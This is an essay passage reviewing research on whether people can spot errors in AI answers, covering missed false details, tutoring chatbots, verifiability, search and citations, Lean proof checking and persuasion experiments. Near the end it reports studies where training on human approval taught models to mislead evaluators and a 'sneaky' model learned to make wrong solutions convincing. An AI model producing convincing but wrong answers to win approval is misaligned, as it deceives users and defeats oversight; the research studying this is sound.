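Readers can overlook an error even when they know the relevant fact. When asked how many animals of each kind Moses took on the Ark, most people answer "two", even if they know it was Noah's Ark. Psychologists call this the Moses illusion. When Erickson and Mattson first demonstrated it in 1981, people answered 52% of such questions as if they contained no error, although they knew the correct names and had been told that some questions would be unanswerable.

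The people in that experiment may have noticed the wrong name and politely ignored it, or not cared enough to read closely. *Moses, money, and multiple-choice* (Speckmann and Unkelbach, 2020) tested both explanations in four experiments with 914 people. Participants answered 40 trivia questions, half of which contained a false detail, and could always choose an option such as "This question can't be answered in this form". In the second experiment, they fell for 54% of the false questions, and still for 52% after questions about facts they didn't know were excluded.

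Paying students for accuracy hardly helped them spot false questions. In the last two experiments, some students gained 30 cents for every correct response and lost 30 cents for every wrong one, and could earn up to €12. They identified 46% of the false questions as unanswerable, compared with 44% for students who had nothing at stake. Both groups wrongly rejected 11% of the ordinary questions, so their ability to tell the two kinds apart (d′) was about 1.1 either way. The students with money at stake fell for slightly fewer false questions, mainly because they chose "don't know" more often.

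In Shaw and Nave's experiment, by contrast, money and feedback together greatly improved people's ability to reject an AI's wrong advice. People could solve those puzzles by thinking harder, but thinking harder about the number of animals on the Ark doesn't help someone who hasn't noticed that the question has the wrong name in it.

Speckmann and Unkelbach favour the partial matching explanation, in which people compare a sentence with what they remember and accept it if enough of it fits. The Ark, the animals and a figure from the Old Testament all fit the story, so people miss the wrong name. The illusion disappears with a name that doesn't fit, such as Nixon. Other researchers found that it weakens when the text is harder to read or the reader is an expert.

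People can miss a false detail like this the first time they see it, whereas in the repetition experiments, having seen a false statement before made people more likely to believe it, even if they knew better. A wrong answer that is nearly right may be harder to catch than an absurd one. Someone who knows what a Go board looks like could read about its "64 squares" and go on to follow the doublings without noticing the mistake, because a board game with squares is close enough. The experiments on missed details used short trivia questions, so extending their results to AI explanations is only plausible.

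### Errors in programming and tutoring

Studies of real tasks show how these problems combine, but they rarely separate the kinds of error as neatly. In *Is Stack Overflow Obsolete?*, Kabir, Kou and colleagues (2023) examined ChatGPT's answers to 517 questions that programmers had posted on Stack Overflow. They found incorrect information in 52% of the answers, and participants in their user study overlooked it 39% of the time. Participants still preferred ChatGPT's answers to the human ones in 35% of cases, because the answers were thorough and well written. The 52% figure describes ChatGPT in 2023 and is no guide to current models. The rate at which people overlook errors may change less, and could even rise if the remaining errors are subtler.

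Students using an AI tutor are less able than programmers to notice errors, because they don't yet know the subject. *When LLMs Hallucinate* describes a mathematics tutoring experiment in which none, half or all of the AI's feedback was false. Learners who received more false feedback rated it as less accurate, so they noticed some of the problem, and those who already knew more mathematics were better at noticing it. Yet the learners whose feedback was entirely false found it more useful than the other two groups did. They also learned more than people who got no feedback, spent more time on the task and were more confused. Feedback that is always wrong may push learners to work out the answer themselves, but the results don't establish this.

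*Supporting Learners' Use of Imperfect Generative Pedagogical Chatbots* (Li, Song and colleagues, 2026) cites earlier research on why learners miss a chatbot's errors: they trust it too much, have too much to think about at once, and care more about finishing the task than about learning. Only the first reason is a mistaken belief about the chatbot, so warning learners that it can be wrong would not address the other two.

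AI tutors can also mislead by failing to mention a problem. In *Share your Screen and Talk to Gemini* (2026), children shared their screens with Google's Gemini while they built programs in Scratch, a visual programming language. The researchers classified 1,170 of Gemini's classroom responses. In 555 of them, the child's program contained an error, and Gemini missed it in 371, or 67%. It reported a nonexistent error in only 48 cases. In one example of a missed error, Gemini said that the child had nested the blocks correctly when they hadn't. The mistake was visible on the screen, but a child who needed to ask for help would have been less likely to recognise it.

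Students who notice a tutor's mistake may still excuse it. In *Can a Robot Really Care About Me?* (2026), computer science students reported ten mistakes by tutors they believed to be human or AI, five for each kind, such as marking a correct answer wrong or misunderstanding a question. The mistakes lowered their opinion of the tutor, but they usually explained them away or played them down, especially if the tutor admitted and corrected the mistake. Excusing a mistake is reasonable once it has been corrected, but riskier when it hasn't, as with the contradictory explanations that Kim and colleagues showed people, most of whom still gave the wrong answer.

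## Claims the reader has no way to verify

A reader who doubts an answer about paint can check the label on the tin, but for many questions people ask an AI assistant, they have no such source to check, or none they could understand.

A reader can verify a claim if she can test it using something other than the answer itself, and if the test is worth the effort. A test is anything that would probably turn out differently if the claim were false. Whether a claim is verifiable therefore depends on who the reader is, when she asks and how much effort a test takes. A pharmacist can look up in a minute whether two medicines are safe together. A patient can phone the pharmacist in the afternoon, but at three in the morning she may have only the chatbot.

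Sometimes a reader can't test a claim because she lacks the knowledge or access that other people have. Sometimes nobody can test it yet, and sometimes people don't agree on what would count as a test. Five invented claims show the differences:

| Claim in an AI answer | Who could test it | What a coherence check could still reveal |
|---|---|---|
| 17 × 24 = 398 | The reader, with a pencil | The answer's own working, 340 + 68, makes 408 |
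| Ibuprofen is safe to take with lithium | A pharmacist, or a reader with the leaflet | A later paragraph warns against the combination |
| Martin Hale ran the village mill in 1743 | Anyone who can get to the parish records | The same answer has him dying in 1740 |
| A town of 40,000 will have over 50,000 people by 2035 | Nobody until 2035 | Growth of 1% a year, which the answer assumes, gives only about 43,700 |
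| It is wrong to read a teenager's messages | People don't agree on a test | The answer allows a father to do what it forbids a mother |

The multiplication is the only claim the reader can check entirely on her own, and even there a quick check can mislead her. The correct answer to 17 × 24 is 408, but 398 also looks right because it is close to 20 × 20 = 400 and ends in 8, as 7 × 4 does.

The claim that ibuprofen is safe to take with lithium is false, because ibuprofen can raise lithium in the blood to dangerous levels. An answer could support the claim with the explanation that ibuprofen treats pain and lithium treats mood disorders. That explanation is true and sounds relevant, and a patient who doesn't know how the body gets rid of lithium has no basis for challenging it.

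No one can test the claim about the mill unless the records survive. It is also an isolated fact, like a birthday, and models are more likely to guess at such facts. Readers will eventually be able to test the forecast, but if the answer had included a 70% chance of growth past 50,000, one outcome wouldn't show whether that estimate was good. Events that a good forecaster calls 70% likely still fail to happen three times in ten, so the reader would need a record of many forecasts.

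Coherence matters most in the moral case. Many philosophers, following John Rawls, test moral views largely by adjusting general principles and judgments about particular cases until they fit together. For them, a contradiction between the rules for fathers and mothers is a serious objection. But two people can hold opposite and equally coherent views about reading the messages, so coherence gives the reader little reason to prefer an answer to its opposite.

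### Explanations that let a reader test the answer

Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, argue that an AI's explanation helps people make decisions only to the extent that it lets them verify the answer. Their standard is complementary performance, which means that a person and an AI together do better than either would alone. The argument has roughly four premises:

1. To do better than the AI, a person must keep most of its right answers and correct some of its wrong ones.
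2. To do that, she must be able to tell which of its answers are right.
3. An explanation helps her tell only if it makes the answer easier to verify.
4. Most explanations describe how the AI reached its answer, which doesn't settle whether the answer is right.

If all four are true, most explanations won't make the pair better than its better member.

The first two premises are mostly arithmetic. A person who accepts every answer is as accurate as the AI, and one who ignores the AI is as accurate as she is alone. If she could verify every answer perfectly, she would keep the share *a* that the AI gets right and solve the rest herself with accuracy *h*, so her total accuracy would be a + (1 − a)h. Fok and Weld imagine an AI that labels only 10% of images correctly. With its help, someone who is right 80% of the time alone would reach 82%, and someone who is right half the time would reach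 55%. So even a very poor AI is useful if people can verify its answers. With a model that is right 95% of the time, a lay reader who could never solve the problem herself would be no more accurate than the model, but she would know which 5% of its answers to ignore.

Premise 3 is most convincing for problems that are hard to solve but easy to check. Colouring a large map with three colours so that no neighbouring countries match can take an extremely long time, but anyone can check a finished map by looking at each border once. A highlighted route through a maze is also easy to check. A valid route proves that the maze has a way out, but a route that crosses a wall doesn't prove that there is none.

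A small change to the question can make the same explanation useless. Suppose a maze has three exits and the AI has to say which is nearest. A valid route to one exit doesn't show that the others are further away. Fok and Weld predict that people would do well if shown the shortest route to each exit. This seems too optimistic, because a reader could compare the three lengths but would have to trust that no shorter routes exist.

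The example for premise 4 is an AI that labels a film review as positive and highlights the reviewer's praise for the special effects. The praise is real, but the review goes on to call the film terrible. An explanation can also be wrong when the answer is right, and a reader who notices the error may reject the answer. By contrast, if the AI says that Einstein was born in Ulm and highlights that statement in a trusted encyclopedia, the reader can see that the answer is right.

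Fok and Weld support the argument with 29 decision tasks from published experiments. In 21, the explanation didn't allow verification, and the person and AI together did no better than the better of the two alone. In five, the explanation allowed verification, and the pair outperformed either alone. These results fit the argument closely, but Fok and Weld classified the explanations themselves after the results were public, and some of their classifications are debatable. For example, they count written reasons for quiz answers as verifiable but written reasons for logic problems as unverifiable, although a reader can in principle follow a logical argument without outside information.

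### When an explanation helps without proving anything

The other three tasks are weak counterexamples, because the explanations may have contributed nothing. People worked with an AI to judge whether a text was positive or negative, solve logic problems or classify images. The pairs did better than either the person or the AI alone, even though the explanations didn't let people verify the answer. But the pairs also did better than either alone when people saw only the AI's answer and its confidence level.

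A stronger counterexample is an AI that diagnoses lung cancer from a scan and highlights a mark outside the lung. A doctor who sees this has good reason to ignore the AI, even though she can't tell from the highlighting whether the patient has cancer. Self-contradictory explanations had a similar effect on some participants in Kim and colleagues' experiment. In Palod and colleagues' experiment, people who said they couldn't solve a problem judged answers somewhat better with a reasoning trace, though this result is based on few judgments.

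Fok and Weld accept that an explanation can expose a glaring flaw, but think this is rare. They also describe verification as a matter of degree, so highlighting 90% of a route through a maze would still help. This makes premise 3 more plausible but harder to refute, because someone could claim that any helpful explanation must have made the answer a little easier to verify.

It seems that an explanation only has to change the odds that an answer is right, but it has to change them a lot if the AI is good. In the earlier example of a model that is right 95% of the time, most answers were right even when the reasons given for them were incoherent. Someone who uses such a model therefore needs something close to verification to improve on its answers. She can still use weaker evidence to decide which answers to look up.

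### Answers that one person can demonstrate to another

Psychologists who study groups have a similar notion, which they call demonstrability. As Fok and Weld describe this research, an answer is demonstrable in a group under four conditions:

- The members share a language or a system of mathematics.
- They have enough information to solve the problem within it.
- Members who can't solve it know enough to recognise a right solution.
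- The member who has solved it has the ability, motivation and time to show the others.

In 1986 Patrick Laughlin and Alan Ellis showed that groups needed only one member with the right answer to solve mathematical problems of this kind. The marriage puzzle that Trouche and colleagues used also meets the conditions, and one person with the right answer usually convinced the group. Questions of value or taste are at the other extreme, because a group can agree on an answer but can't demonstrate that it is right.

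A lay reader who asks a specialist question usually doesn't meet the third condition. Even if the AI gives the right answer and explains it well, she doesn't know enough to recognise that it is right. The 13-year-olds who discussed angular speed were in this position, and the discussion made their answers worse.

Demonstrability also affects whether an unconvincing explanation gives a reader reason to doubt the answer. The right answer to the marriage puzzle should come with an argument she can follow to the end, so an answer without one is suspect. But if she asks about lithium and knows no pharmacology, a correct explanation might convince her no more than a false one.

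### Relying on someone who knows more

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig argued that a person can have good reason to believe something without having any of the evidence for it, as long as she has good reason to think an expert has good reasons to believe it. He considered relying on experts unavoidable and often more rational than thinking for oneself, because someone who tried to work everything out alone would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. Experts also depend on one another. Hardwig described a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have produced all the evidence for its result.

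On this view, the patient who phones a pharmacist still doesn't have the evidence about lithium herself, but she has found a source she has better reason to trust. The call counts as a test because the pharmacist's reply depends on the facts about the drugs and not on what the chatbot wrote.

Fok and Weld reach a similar conclusion about AI. They think a person who is right 60% of the time should, when unsure, rely on an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, and that doing so is sensible even if the answer turns out to be wrong. But she needs a reason to believe the AI is that accurate, and an explanation that seems sensible can't give her one if she can't judge it.

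In *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?* (2001), the philosopher Alvin Goldman asks how a novice can choose between two experts who disagree. He calls a statement esoteric if the novice can't assess it from her own knowledge, and exoteric if she can. An economist's claim about what causes inflation is esoteric to most people, while a claim about the price of bread in their local shop is exoteric. Experts often support esoteric conclusions with esoteric premises, so the novice can't assess the argument by checking whether its premises are true.

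Goldman nevertheless listed five kinds of evidence that she can use. Each has problems, and an AI user has only a limited version of each:

| Evidence | Main problem | What an AI user has |
|---|---|---|
| The experts' arguments | She can't assess esoteric premises | Usually the argument for one answer |
| Agreement by other experts | They may be repeating one another | Other models, which may share the same errors |
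| Other people's assessments of the experts, including qualifications | She has to trust the people who made them | Test scores and outside evaluations, which may not cover her kind of question |
| The experts' interests and biases | Experts can hide them, or a whole field can share them | General knowledge that companies want to keep users and train models on people's preferences |
| The experts' past records | She may be unable to tell whether their past claims were right | Her own experience and published error rates |

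A novice can get some evidence from a debate without understanding the premises. If one expert answers every objection and the other keeps ignoring objections, the first may know more. Goldman called this indirect justification, because the novice infers which expert is more competent from how each one argues. He also warned that a quick, smooth reply may show only that someone is good at debating. This evidence is weaker still with a chatbot, which replies quickly and smoothly whether or not it is right.

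Goldman thought an expert's track record might be the best evidence a novice has. A novice can't check an astronomer's prediction of an eclipse when she makes it, but can see on the day whether she was right. Novices can also tell whether a mechanic's repair worked without knowing how engines work. Similarly, a user can find out whether an assistant's instructions for fixing a printer were right by trying them. She gets no such feedback if she asks about an old miller or the causes of inflation.

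A user's own record of verified answers also has to be long to show that errors are rare. If a model is wrong 14% of the time, a user who verifies 20 answers has about a 5% chance of finding them all correct. To rule out an error rate of 3% with the same confidence, she would need to verify about 100 answers and find no errors. Even then, the record applies only to questions like the ones she verified.

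### Judging medical answers without medical knowledge

About one in six American adults consults a chatbot for health information at least once a month. *People Overtrust AI-Generated Medical Advice despite Low Accuracy* (Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues, 2025) tested how 300 people without medical expertise judged answers to health questions. Doctors on an online health platform wrote some of the answers. OpenAI's early model GPT-3 generated the rest, which physicians had sorted into high and low accuracy.

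Participants couldn't reliably tell the doctors' answers from the AI's. They rated the accurate AI answers as more valid, trustworthy and complete than the doctors' answers, and rated the inaccurate ones about the same as the doctors'. They also said they were likely to follow the inaccurate advice, including advice that was potentially harmful or would have led them to seek unnecessary medical care.

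The doctors' answers are an imperfect comparison because people may have responded to differences in length and style. Shekar and colleagues also measured trust and intentions, not how often people flagged wrong answers, so their results don't give a d′. But the results suggest that people without medical knowledge can find bad medical advice about as convincing as a doctor's. Newer models make far fewer mistakes than GPT-3, but that doesn't make the remaining mistakes easier for a patient to recognise.

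Participants trusted accurate AI answers more when they believed the answers came from a doctor. In Goldman's terms, they were relying on qualifications, which is reasonable when a reader can't assess the content. But relying on a label helps only if the label is true, and participants couldn't tell from these labels whether a doctor had checked the answer.

### What happens when readers look things up

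A search can give a reader evidence that doesn't depend on the assistant. *Catch Me if You Search* (Nahar, Lee and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this helps. Each of the 560 American participants rated the accuracy of nine answers by GPT-4, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 to general questions on subjects such as health and law. Three answers were right, three had a minor error and three had a major one. Some participants saw only the answers, some also saw the top three Google results for each question, and some had to run a search themselves and upload a screenshot of the results.

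| Average accuracy rating, out of 5 | Right answers | Minor errors | Major errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 3.98 | 3.66 | 3.01 |
| Google results shown | 3.99 | 3.37 | 2.65 |
| Own search | 4.16 | 3.42 | 2.63 |

Search results lowered people's ratings of wrong answers without lowering their ratings of right ones, so people became better at telling the two apart. The gap in ratings between right answers and answers with minor errors grew from 0.32 points to 0.62 with the Google results and 0.74 with people's own searches. Explanations helped much less in the experiment by Kim and colleagues.

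Searching was still far from a complete remedy. About 91% of the search results included a correct answer, yet people who searched for themselves rated answers with minor errors 3.42 on average, above the middle of the scale. They may have skimmed the results or missed a small difference in detail. The experiment also either made people search or showed them the results, which doesn't happen in ordinary use.

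Only people who searched for themselves rated the right answers higher, and the difference was small and barely statistically significant. Nahar and colleagues suggest that people are suspicious when an AI presents evidence that confirms its own answer. People who searched for themselves were also more confident in their ratings of right answers. Both search groups rated the models lower overall than people who saw only the answers did, so a company that helps its users find errors may make its product less popular.

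The benefit of searching depends on what the reader finds. Nahar and colleagues cite a 2024 paper in *Nature* by Aslett and others, which found that searching online to evaluate misinformation can make people more likely to believe it. A reader who copies a false claim into a search engine may find pages that repeat it, and those pages may not be independent sources.

### Citations as a sign of trustworthiness

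Many assistants put links next to their answers, which makes it easier to look things up, but readers may treat the links themselves as evidence. In *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Responses*, Ding, Facciani and colleagues had 303 people ask a chatbot ten questions each in March 2024 and rate their trust in the answers from 1 to 10. The answers came from ChatGPT running GPT-4 and had zero, one or five citations. Some participants saw citations to web pages relevant to the answer, while others saw random pages that the system had found for other people's questions.

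People trusted answers with citations more than answers without them, even when the citations were random, but they trusted random citations less than relevant ones. Five citations produced no more trust than one.

People used the mouse to check citations for 193 of the 1,976 answers that had them, or about 10%. More than half of the people who saw citations never checked one. Those who checked trusted the answers less. Checking may have lowered their trust, or they may have checked because they already doubted the answer, and the experiment can't separate the two.

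Ding and colleagues didn't measure whether the answers were right, so some of the extra trust may have been deserved. But even their relevant citations were weaker evidence than they looked, because ChatGPT wrote the answer before the system searched Google for pages relevant to it. The pages therefore couldn't have been the answer's sources, though a reader who opened them could still use them to test the claim.

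A reader can usually check that a cited paper exists by searching for its title, but even professional authors and editors don't always do this. According to Retraction Watch's *‘Give this paper a good review’*, an analysis of biomedical papers from the first seven weeks of 2026 found that about one in 277 cited a paper that doesn't exist, compared with one in 2,828 in 2023. A real paper may still not support the claim it is cited for, and a lay reader who finds a cited paper on lithium may not understand it well enough to tell.

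### Proofs that a program can check

In mathematics, a program can now check reasoning that the reader can't. Lean is a programming language in which people can write a theorem and its proof so precisely that a small program, called the kernel, can check whether each step follows from fixed rules. It accepts the proof only if every step does, however well or badly the argument reads. Translating an ordinary proof into Lean used to take experts a long time. Taylor (2026) explains in *Lean for the working mathematician* that AI now lets mathematicians with a subscription to a leading model verify their own papers this way.

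On October 6, 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an internal model, with solutions or partial progress on 372 mathematical problems. The next day it withdrew three of them because of a sign error (Retraction Watch, *OpenAI withdraws three preprints a day after releasing 722 manuscripts*, 2026). The error invalidated an argument in one manuscript and a construction that the other two relied on. The three could be consistent with one another and still be wrong, because they shared the mistake. OpenAI also revised 14 others, in some cases to repair a proof.

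About 45% of the manuscripts came with some Lean code, but the three withdrawn ones didn't. A full translation into Lean would very probably have exposed the problem, since the kernel would have rejected a step that depended on the wrong sign. Most of the manuscripts didn't include the prompts or any account of the model's attempts. Leech, Fraser and Grietzer (2026), in *On mass-produced math*, count only ten that did. This omission hardly matters for judging whether a theorem is true.

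The kernel can't check whether the theorem in the code is the one the reader cares about. The Xena Project's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026) gives an example based on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ if n is 3 or more. A short Lean version looks right but is false, because it allows zero and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. Lean accepts it as a properly written statement, although it would reject any attempted proof.

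A mistake that makes a theorem easier is more dangerous. Suppose the code covered only values of n that are multiples of 4, a case that mathematicians proved centuries before the full theorem. Lean would accept a correct proof of that case, and someone who saw only that the check had succeeded might think the proof covered every n.

Something similar can happen even when the code has no mistakes. Of the 290 OpenAI theorems with Lean code, the Xena Project counts about 38 whose code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves Lech's multiplicity conjecture, an algebra problem open since 1960, but the main theorem in its code is only a corollary from the paper. OpenAI never said that the code covered the main results in these cases, but a reader could wrongly assume that it did because the papers come with Lean code.

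Running a check can take more computing power than the reader has. When Anthropic produced a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, it asked the Lean expert who wrote the Xena Project's post to look at the 13 million lines of code. His own computer ran out of memory, and he couldn't run the check until Anthropic lent him a machine with 96 processor cores.

The kernel can have bugs too. De Moura (2026), in *Lean Now Ships with Verified Kernels*, reports that AI agents are very good at finding them. Lean now comes with four additional kernels, and users can check a proof with all of them. One has a proof that it is consistent, which rules out programming mistakes in the kernel but not in the software that runs it. Another is a translation of that kernel into a different programming language. The two share a method, so they aren't fully independent checks, but the software that runs one is unlikely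 to have the same fault as the software that runs the other.

A lay reader could learn to run these programs without understanding the proof, but she would still need someone who knows both Lean and the subject to confirm that the code states the right theorem. This is usually easy for a short statement, but a statement can depend on thousands of lines of definitions. The company Axiom has published a Lean proof of the classification of finite simple groups, which lists all the basic building blocks of a large class of mathematical objects. The definitions that give the theorem its meaning are in about 5,600 lines of AI-generated code. When the Xena Project's post was written, its author had met nobody who had carefully checked the definitions for the list's 26 exceptional cases.

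He considers the proof the best evidence that the definitions are right. If one of the groups on the list had the wrong definition, the list would probably be incomplete, the theorem would be false and Lean would have rejected the proof. This coherence check is much stronger than one a reader can make on ordinary prose, because Lean's kernel doesn't let contradictions through or accept a step that merely sounds right. But it would miss a definition that was too broad. If one entry on the list accidentally included every finite simple group, the theorem would be true and very easy to prove, so somebody still has to read the definitions.

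## Arguments for wrong answers and the effect of hearing the other side

Even a reader who can't verify an answer could learn something from its reasons if wrong answers tended to come with less convincing ones. The truth advantage measures this as the share of people persuaded by arguments for true conclusions minus the share persuaded by arguments for false ones. In the puzzle experiments by Trouche and colleagues, the advantage was very large because arguments for wrong answers persuaded almost nobody. It is much smaller for AI arguments on harder questions.

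### Talking people into right and wrong answers

In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026), people discussed questions with an assistant that argued for whichever answer the researchers had assigned it. Half of the 30 two-choice questions were about physics, and the rest were about probability, logic and general facts. One asked which way a helium balloon moves inside a car that accelerates forward (the correct answer is forward). Students in a trial run got 47% of the questions right.

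Participants answered all 30 questions and rated their confidence, then discussed five of them with the assistant for up to five minutes each and answered those again. The instructions warned that the assistant might not always be correct, but didn't mention that it had been instructed to persuade them. In the first four conversations, it argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always argued against the participant's own answer. The table shows how many people it persuaded in the fifth conversation.

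| Experiment | Last question | Learned the right answer after each conversation | Assistant always right before | Right half the time | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1: 123 students, GPT-4.5 | One they were unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2: 128 students, GPT-4.5 | One they were unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3: 106 students, GPT-4.5 | One they had right and felt sure about | Yes | 67% | | 21% |
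| 3: 97 students, GPT-4.5 | One they had right and felt sure about | No | 38% | | 48% |
| 4: 140 adults, GPT-5 | One they felt sure about | Yes | 90% | 55% | |

The figures in the first two rows are high partly because people were unsure of their answers. Jones and colleagues estimate that, given this uncertainty, about 40% of the people in the first experiment would have switched by chance.

In the third experiment, each student's last question was one they had answered correctly, with an average confidence of 95%. The assistant persuaded 42% of them to change their answer. Of another 217 students who saw only a one-line hint stating the wrong answer, 17% switched.

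Without feedback, an assistant that had been wrong four times in a row was no less persuasive afterward. In the second experiment, students resisted the assistant more in the early conversations if it was wrong. When it disagreed with them, it persuaded 53% if it was always wrong and 83% if it was always right. But those who had resisted didn't become warier of the assistant itself, and both versions were equally persuasive in the last conversation.

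### How the advantage depends on confidence

Jones and colleagues measured the truth advantage separately from the assistant's track record by combining participants' first conversations, when the assistant had no track record, with the last conversations in which it was equally likely to be right or wrong. They counted only cases where the assistant disagreed with the participant. The d′ values below treat participants who refused to switch as having flagged the assistant's answer.

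| Adviser | Won over when the adviser was right | Won over when the adviser was wrong | d′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI, first conversation | 82% | 60% | 0.7 |
| AI, last conversation | 81% | 78% | 0.1 |
| AI, both | 81% | 71% | 0.3 |
| Another participant, both | 59% | 34% | 0.6 |

Participants were about 90% confident on average before the first conversation and 47% before the last, which probably explains most of the difference between the first two rows. In a statistical model of these results, the truth advantage was about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident and 17 points for people who were 90% confident. Nearly all of the increase came from people who had started with the right answer. As their confidence rose from 50% to 90%, the predicted share persuaded by a false argument fell from 82% to 60%. Among people who had started with the wrong answer, the predicted share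 persuaded by a true argument fell only from 83% to 77%.

Confident people who are right often know something that conflicts with the false argument. But readers can't tell from their own confidence whether they are right, because 45% of the answers participants gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Someone who asks an AI about an unfamiliar subject is also more like the participants with 50% confidence, for whom the advantage almost disappeared.

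The reasons themselves did make some difference. Among students in the third experiment who got no feedback, a bare hint in the first four rounds persuaded 25% when it was right and 32% when it was wrong. Conversations persuaded 81% when the answer argued for was right and 48% when it was wrong. Arguing added 56 percentage points for right answers and 16 for wrong ones. Some of this gap may come from growing trust or distrust, because each student met only true positions or only false ones, and the gap was just 6 points in the first conversation.

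The arguments for wrong answers were worse, but people who were unsure of the answer mostly couldn't see the difference. A later model, GPT-5.5, classified the conversations and found false statements in 94% of those where an AI argued for a wrong answer, compared with 7% where it argued for a right one.

One wrong answer was hard to defend. A sourdough starter doubles in size every day and fills its jar on day 10, so the jar is half full on day 9. When GPT-4.5 had to argue for day 5 instead, it gave up in 54% of conversations. Anyone can check that answer, because a jar half full on day 5 would be full on day 6.

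In the last conversations of the fourth experiment, GPT-5 persuaded 63% of people when it was wrong. Human advisers persuaded 65% when they were right, 43% when they defended wrong answers they believed, and 26% when they had to defend wrong answers they had rejected themselves. A chatbot's ordinary mistakes could be more convincing than these assigned falsehoods, because the chatbot is defending the answer it would give anyway. They could also be less convincing, because nobody has told the chatbot to lie and persuade people. Participants had no money at stake, and might have resisted more if they had.

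### Wrong explanations of news headlines

In *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025) tested short written explanations. They had 589 Americans rate 20 headlines from 1 ("definitely false") to 5 ("definitely true"), read an AI's verdict on each and revise their ratings if they wished. About half of the verdicts were wrong. Some participants saw only the verdict, while others also saw an explanation written by GPT-3. Wrong verdicts with explanations raised belief in false headlines by 0.32 points more than wrong verdicts alone, and lowered belief in true headlines by 0.72 points more.

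The paper also reports that deceptive explanations changed people's ratings more than honest ones did, by 0.40 points for true headlines and 0.29 for false ones. This apparent reversal of the truth advantage may only reflect how far ratings could move in each direction. Someone who already rates a true headline 4 can go up by one point or down by three, so if people's first ratings were at all accurate, a wrong verdict had more room to change them. Jones and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing only people who disagreed with the adviser.

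Danry and colleagues also classified each explanation as logically valid if its being true would guarantee that the verdict was right, and as invalid otherwise. An earlier version of the paper, *Deceptive AI systems that give explanations are more convincing than honest AI* (2024), quotes an explanation that a headline about Newsmax planning to expand was true because the network had been a vocal supporter of Donald Trump and had hired his former campaign manager. Both statements could be true of a network with no plans to expand, so by this definition the explanation is invalid.

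People believed false headlines 0.35 points less when the explanation was logically invalid than when it was valid. For true headlines that the AI called false, validity made no significant difference. The abstract's claim that people find invalid explanations less credible therefore holds for only one of the two kinds of headline. Even that result rests on few examples, because the study used only 28 headlines in total, each with one deceptive explanation.

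### Training for approval and training for easy checking

Developers often train a model on human approval. People rate answers, a second model learns to predict the ratings, and the developers train the first model to give answers with high predicted ratings. If raters approve wrong answers that look right, this training could teach the model to produce more of them.

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested this with small models of the time. In two versions of the experiment, a model answered questions about a long story and argued for its answer, and evaluators had the story and three minutes to judge it. In a third, programmers had ten minutes to judge a computer program. Training hardly improved the models' accuracy, but it made their mistakes harder to catch:

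| Task | Wrong answers approved before training | Wrong answers approved after training |
|---|---|---|
| Story questions, ratings model made for the task | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, general ratings model | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Training removed some of the contradictions that a reader checking for coherence could have found. Before training, the model might start by defending one answer and end by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. After training, it defended wrong answers consistently, with invented evidence that sounded more relevant.

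Chandna, Fluri and Carroll later examined the code and reported in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* that the training program had cut the stories so short that 86–88% of the examples no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The model that predicted ratings wasn't given the story. Neither it nor the model being trained could learn which answers were right, so training could reward only arguments that sounded good. When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full stories and used a newer model, its accuracy rose from 49% to 72%. They reran only one of the three versions and didn't repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows how convincing that model's remaining mistakes were.

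The original result is therefore poor evidence about ordinary training, but it shows what can happen when the ratings carry no information about the truth. Real raters could create a milder version of the same problem on questions they can't check. Similarly, in the political persuasion experiment with nearly 77,000 participants that Maynard cites, the methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

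Developers can also train models to write solutions that are easier to check. Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI did this with school mathematics problems in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained a small model, the verifier, to recognise correct solutions. They also trained a larger model to write solutions the verifier would accept, rewarding correct ones in its "helpful" role and wrong ones in its "sneaky" role. As training went on, people working under a time limit judged the helpful model's solutions more accurately.

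After this training, the helpful model solved fewer problems than a model trained only to be correct. The method can make an honest model's reasoning easier to check, but people became worse at judging the sneaky model's solutions as it was trained to make wrong answers convincing. A reader can't tell from a solution's clarity which kind of training produced it.

### What a second argument can add

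If a reader sees an argument for each answer, she can choose between them instead of judging one argument on its own. Signal detection theory predicts how much this should help. Suppose she finds true arguments more convincing than false ones by a distance of d′ on average, and has no general tendency to accept or reject what she reads. Then:

share correct with one argument = Φ(d′/2)

share correct with both = Φ(d′/√2)

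Φ reverses the function z, turning a distance along a bell curve back into a share. The second formula has a smaller divisor because the reader has two pieces of evidence. This assumes that the strengths of the two arguments vary independently.

| d′ | One argument | Both arguments |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.3 | 56% | 58% |
| 1 | 69% | 76% |
| 2 | 84% | 92% |

A second argument multiplies the existing truth advantage. If that advantage is zero, the reader has two equally convincing arguments and can only guess. Jones and colleagues' results imply a d′ of 0.3, at which a second argument raises her accuracy by about two percentage points. It can help more only if it changes how she sees the first argument, for example by pointing out what the first leaves out.

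Si, Goyal and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, had 80 online workers fact-check claims using search results, a model's explanations, or both. People who read a one-sided explanation were about as accurate as people who used search results, and faster, but they relied on the explanation too much when it was wrong. When the model explained both why the claim might be true and why it might be false, people relied less on wrong explanations but still weren't significantly more accurate than people who used search results. Showing search results and explanations together was no better than showing search results alone.

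This fits the small and uncertain benefit of two-sided arguments in Palod and colleagues' experiment. Search results can contain facts that neither side mentions, and the people who wrote those pages weren't trying to support or attack the AI's answer.

### Several answers to the same question

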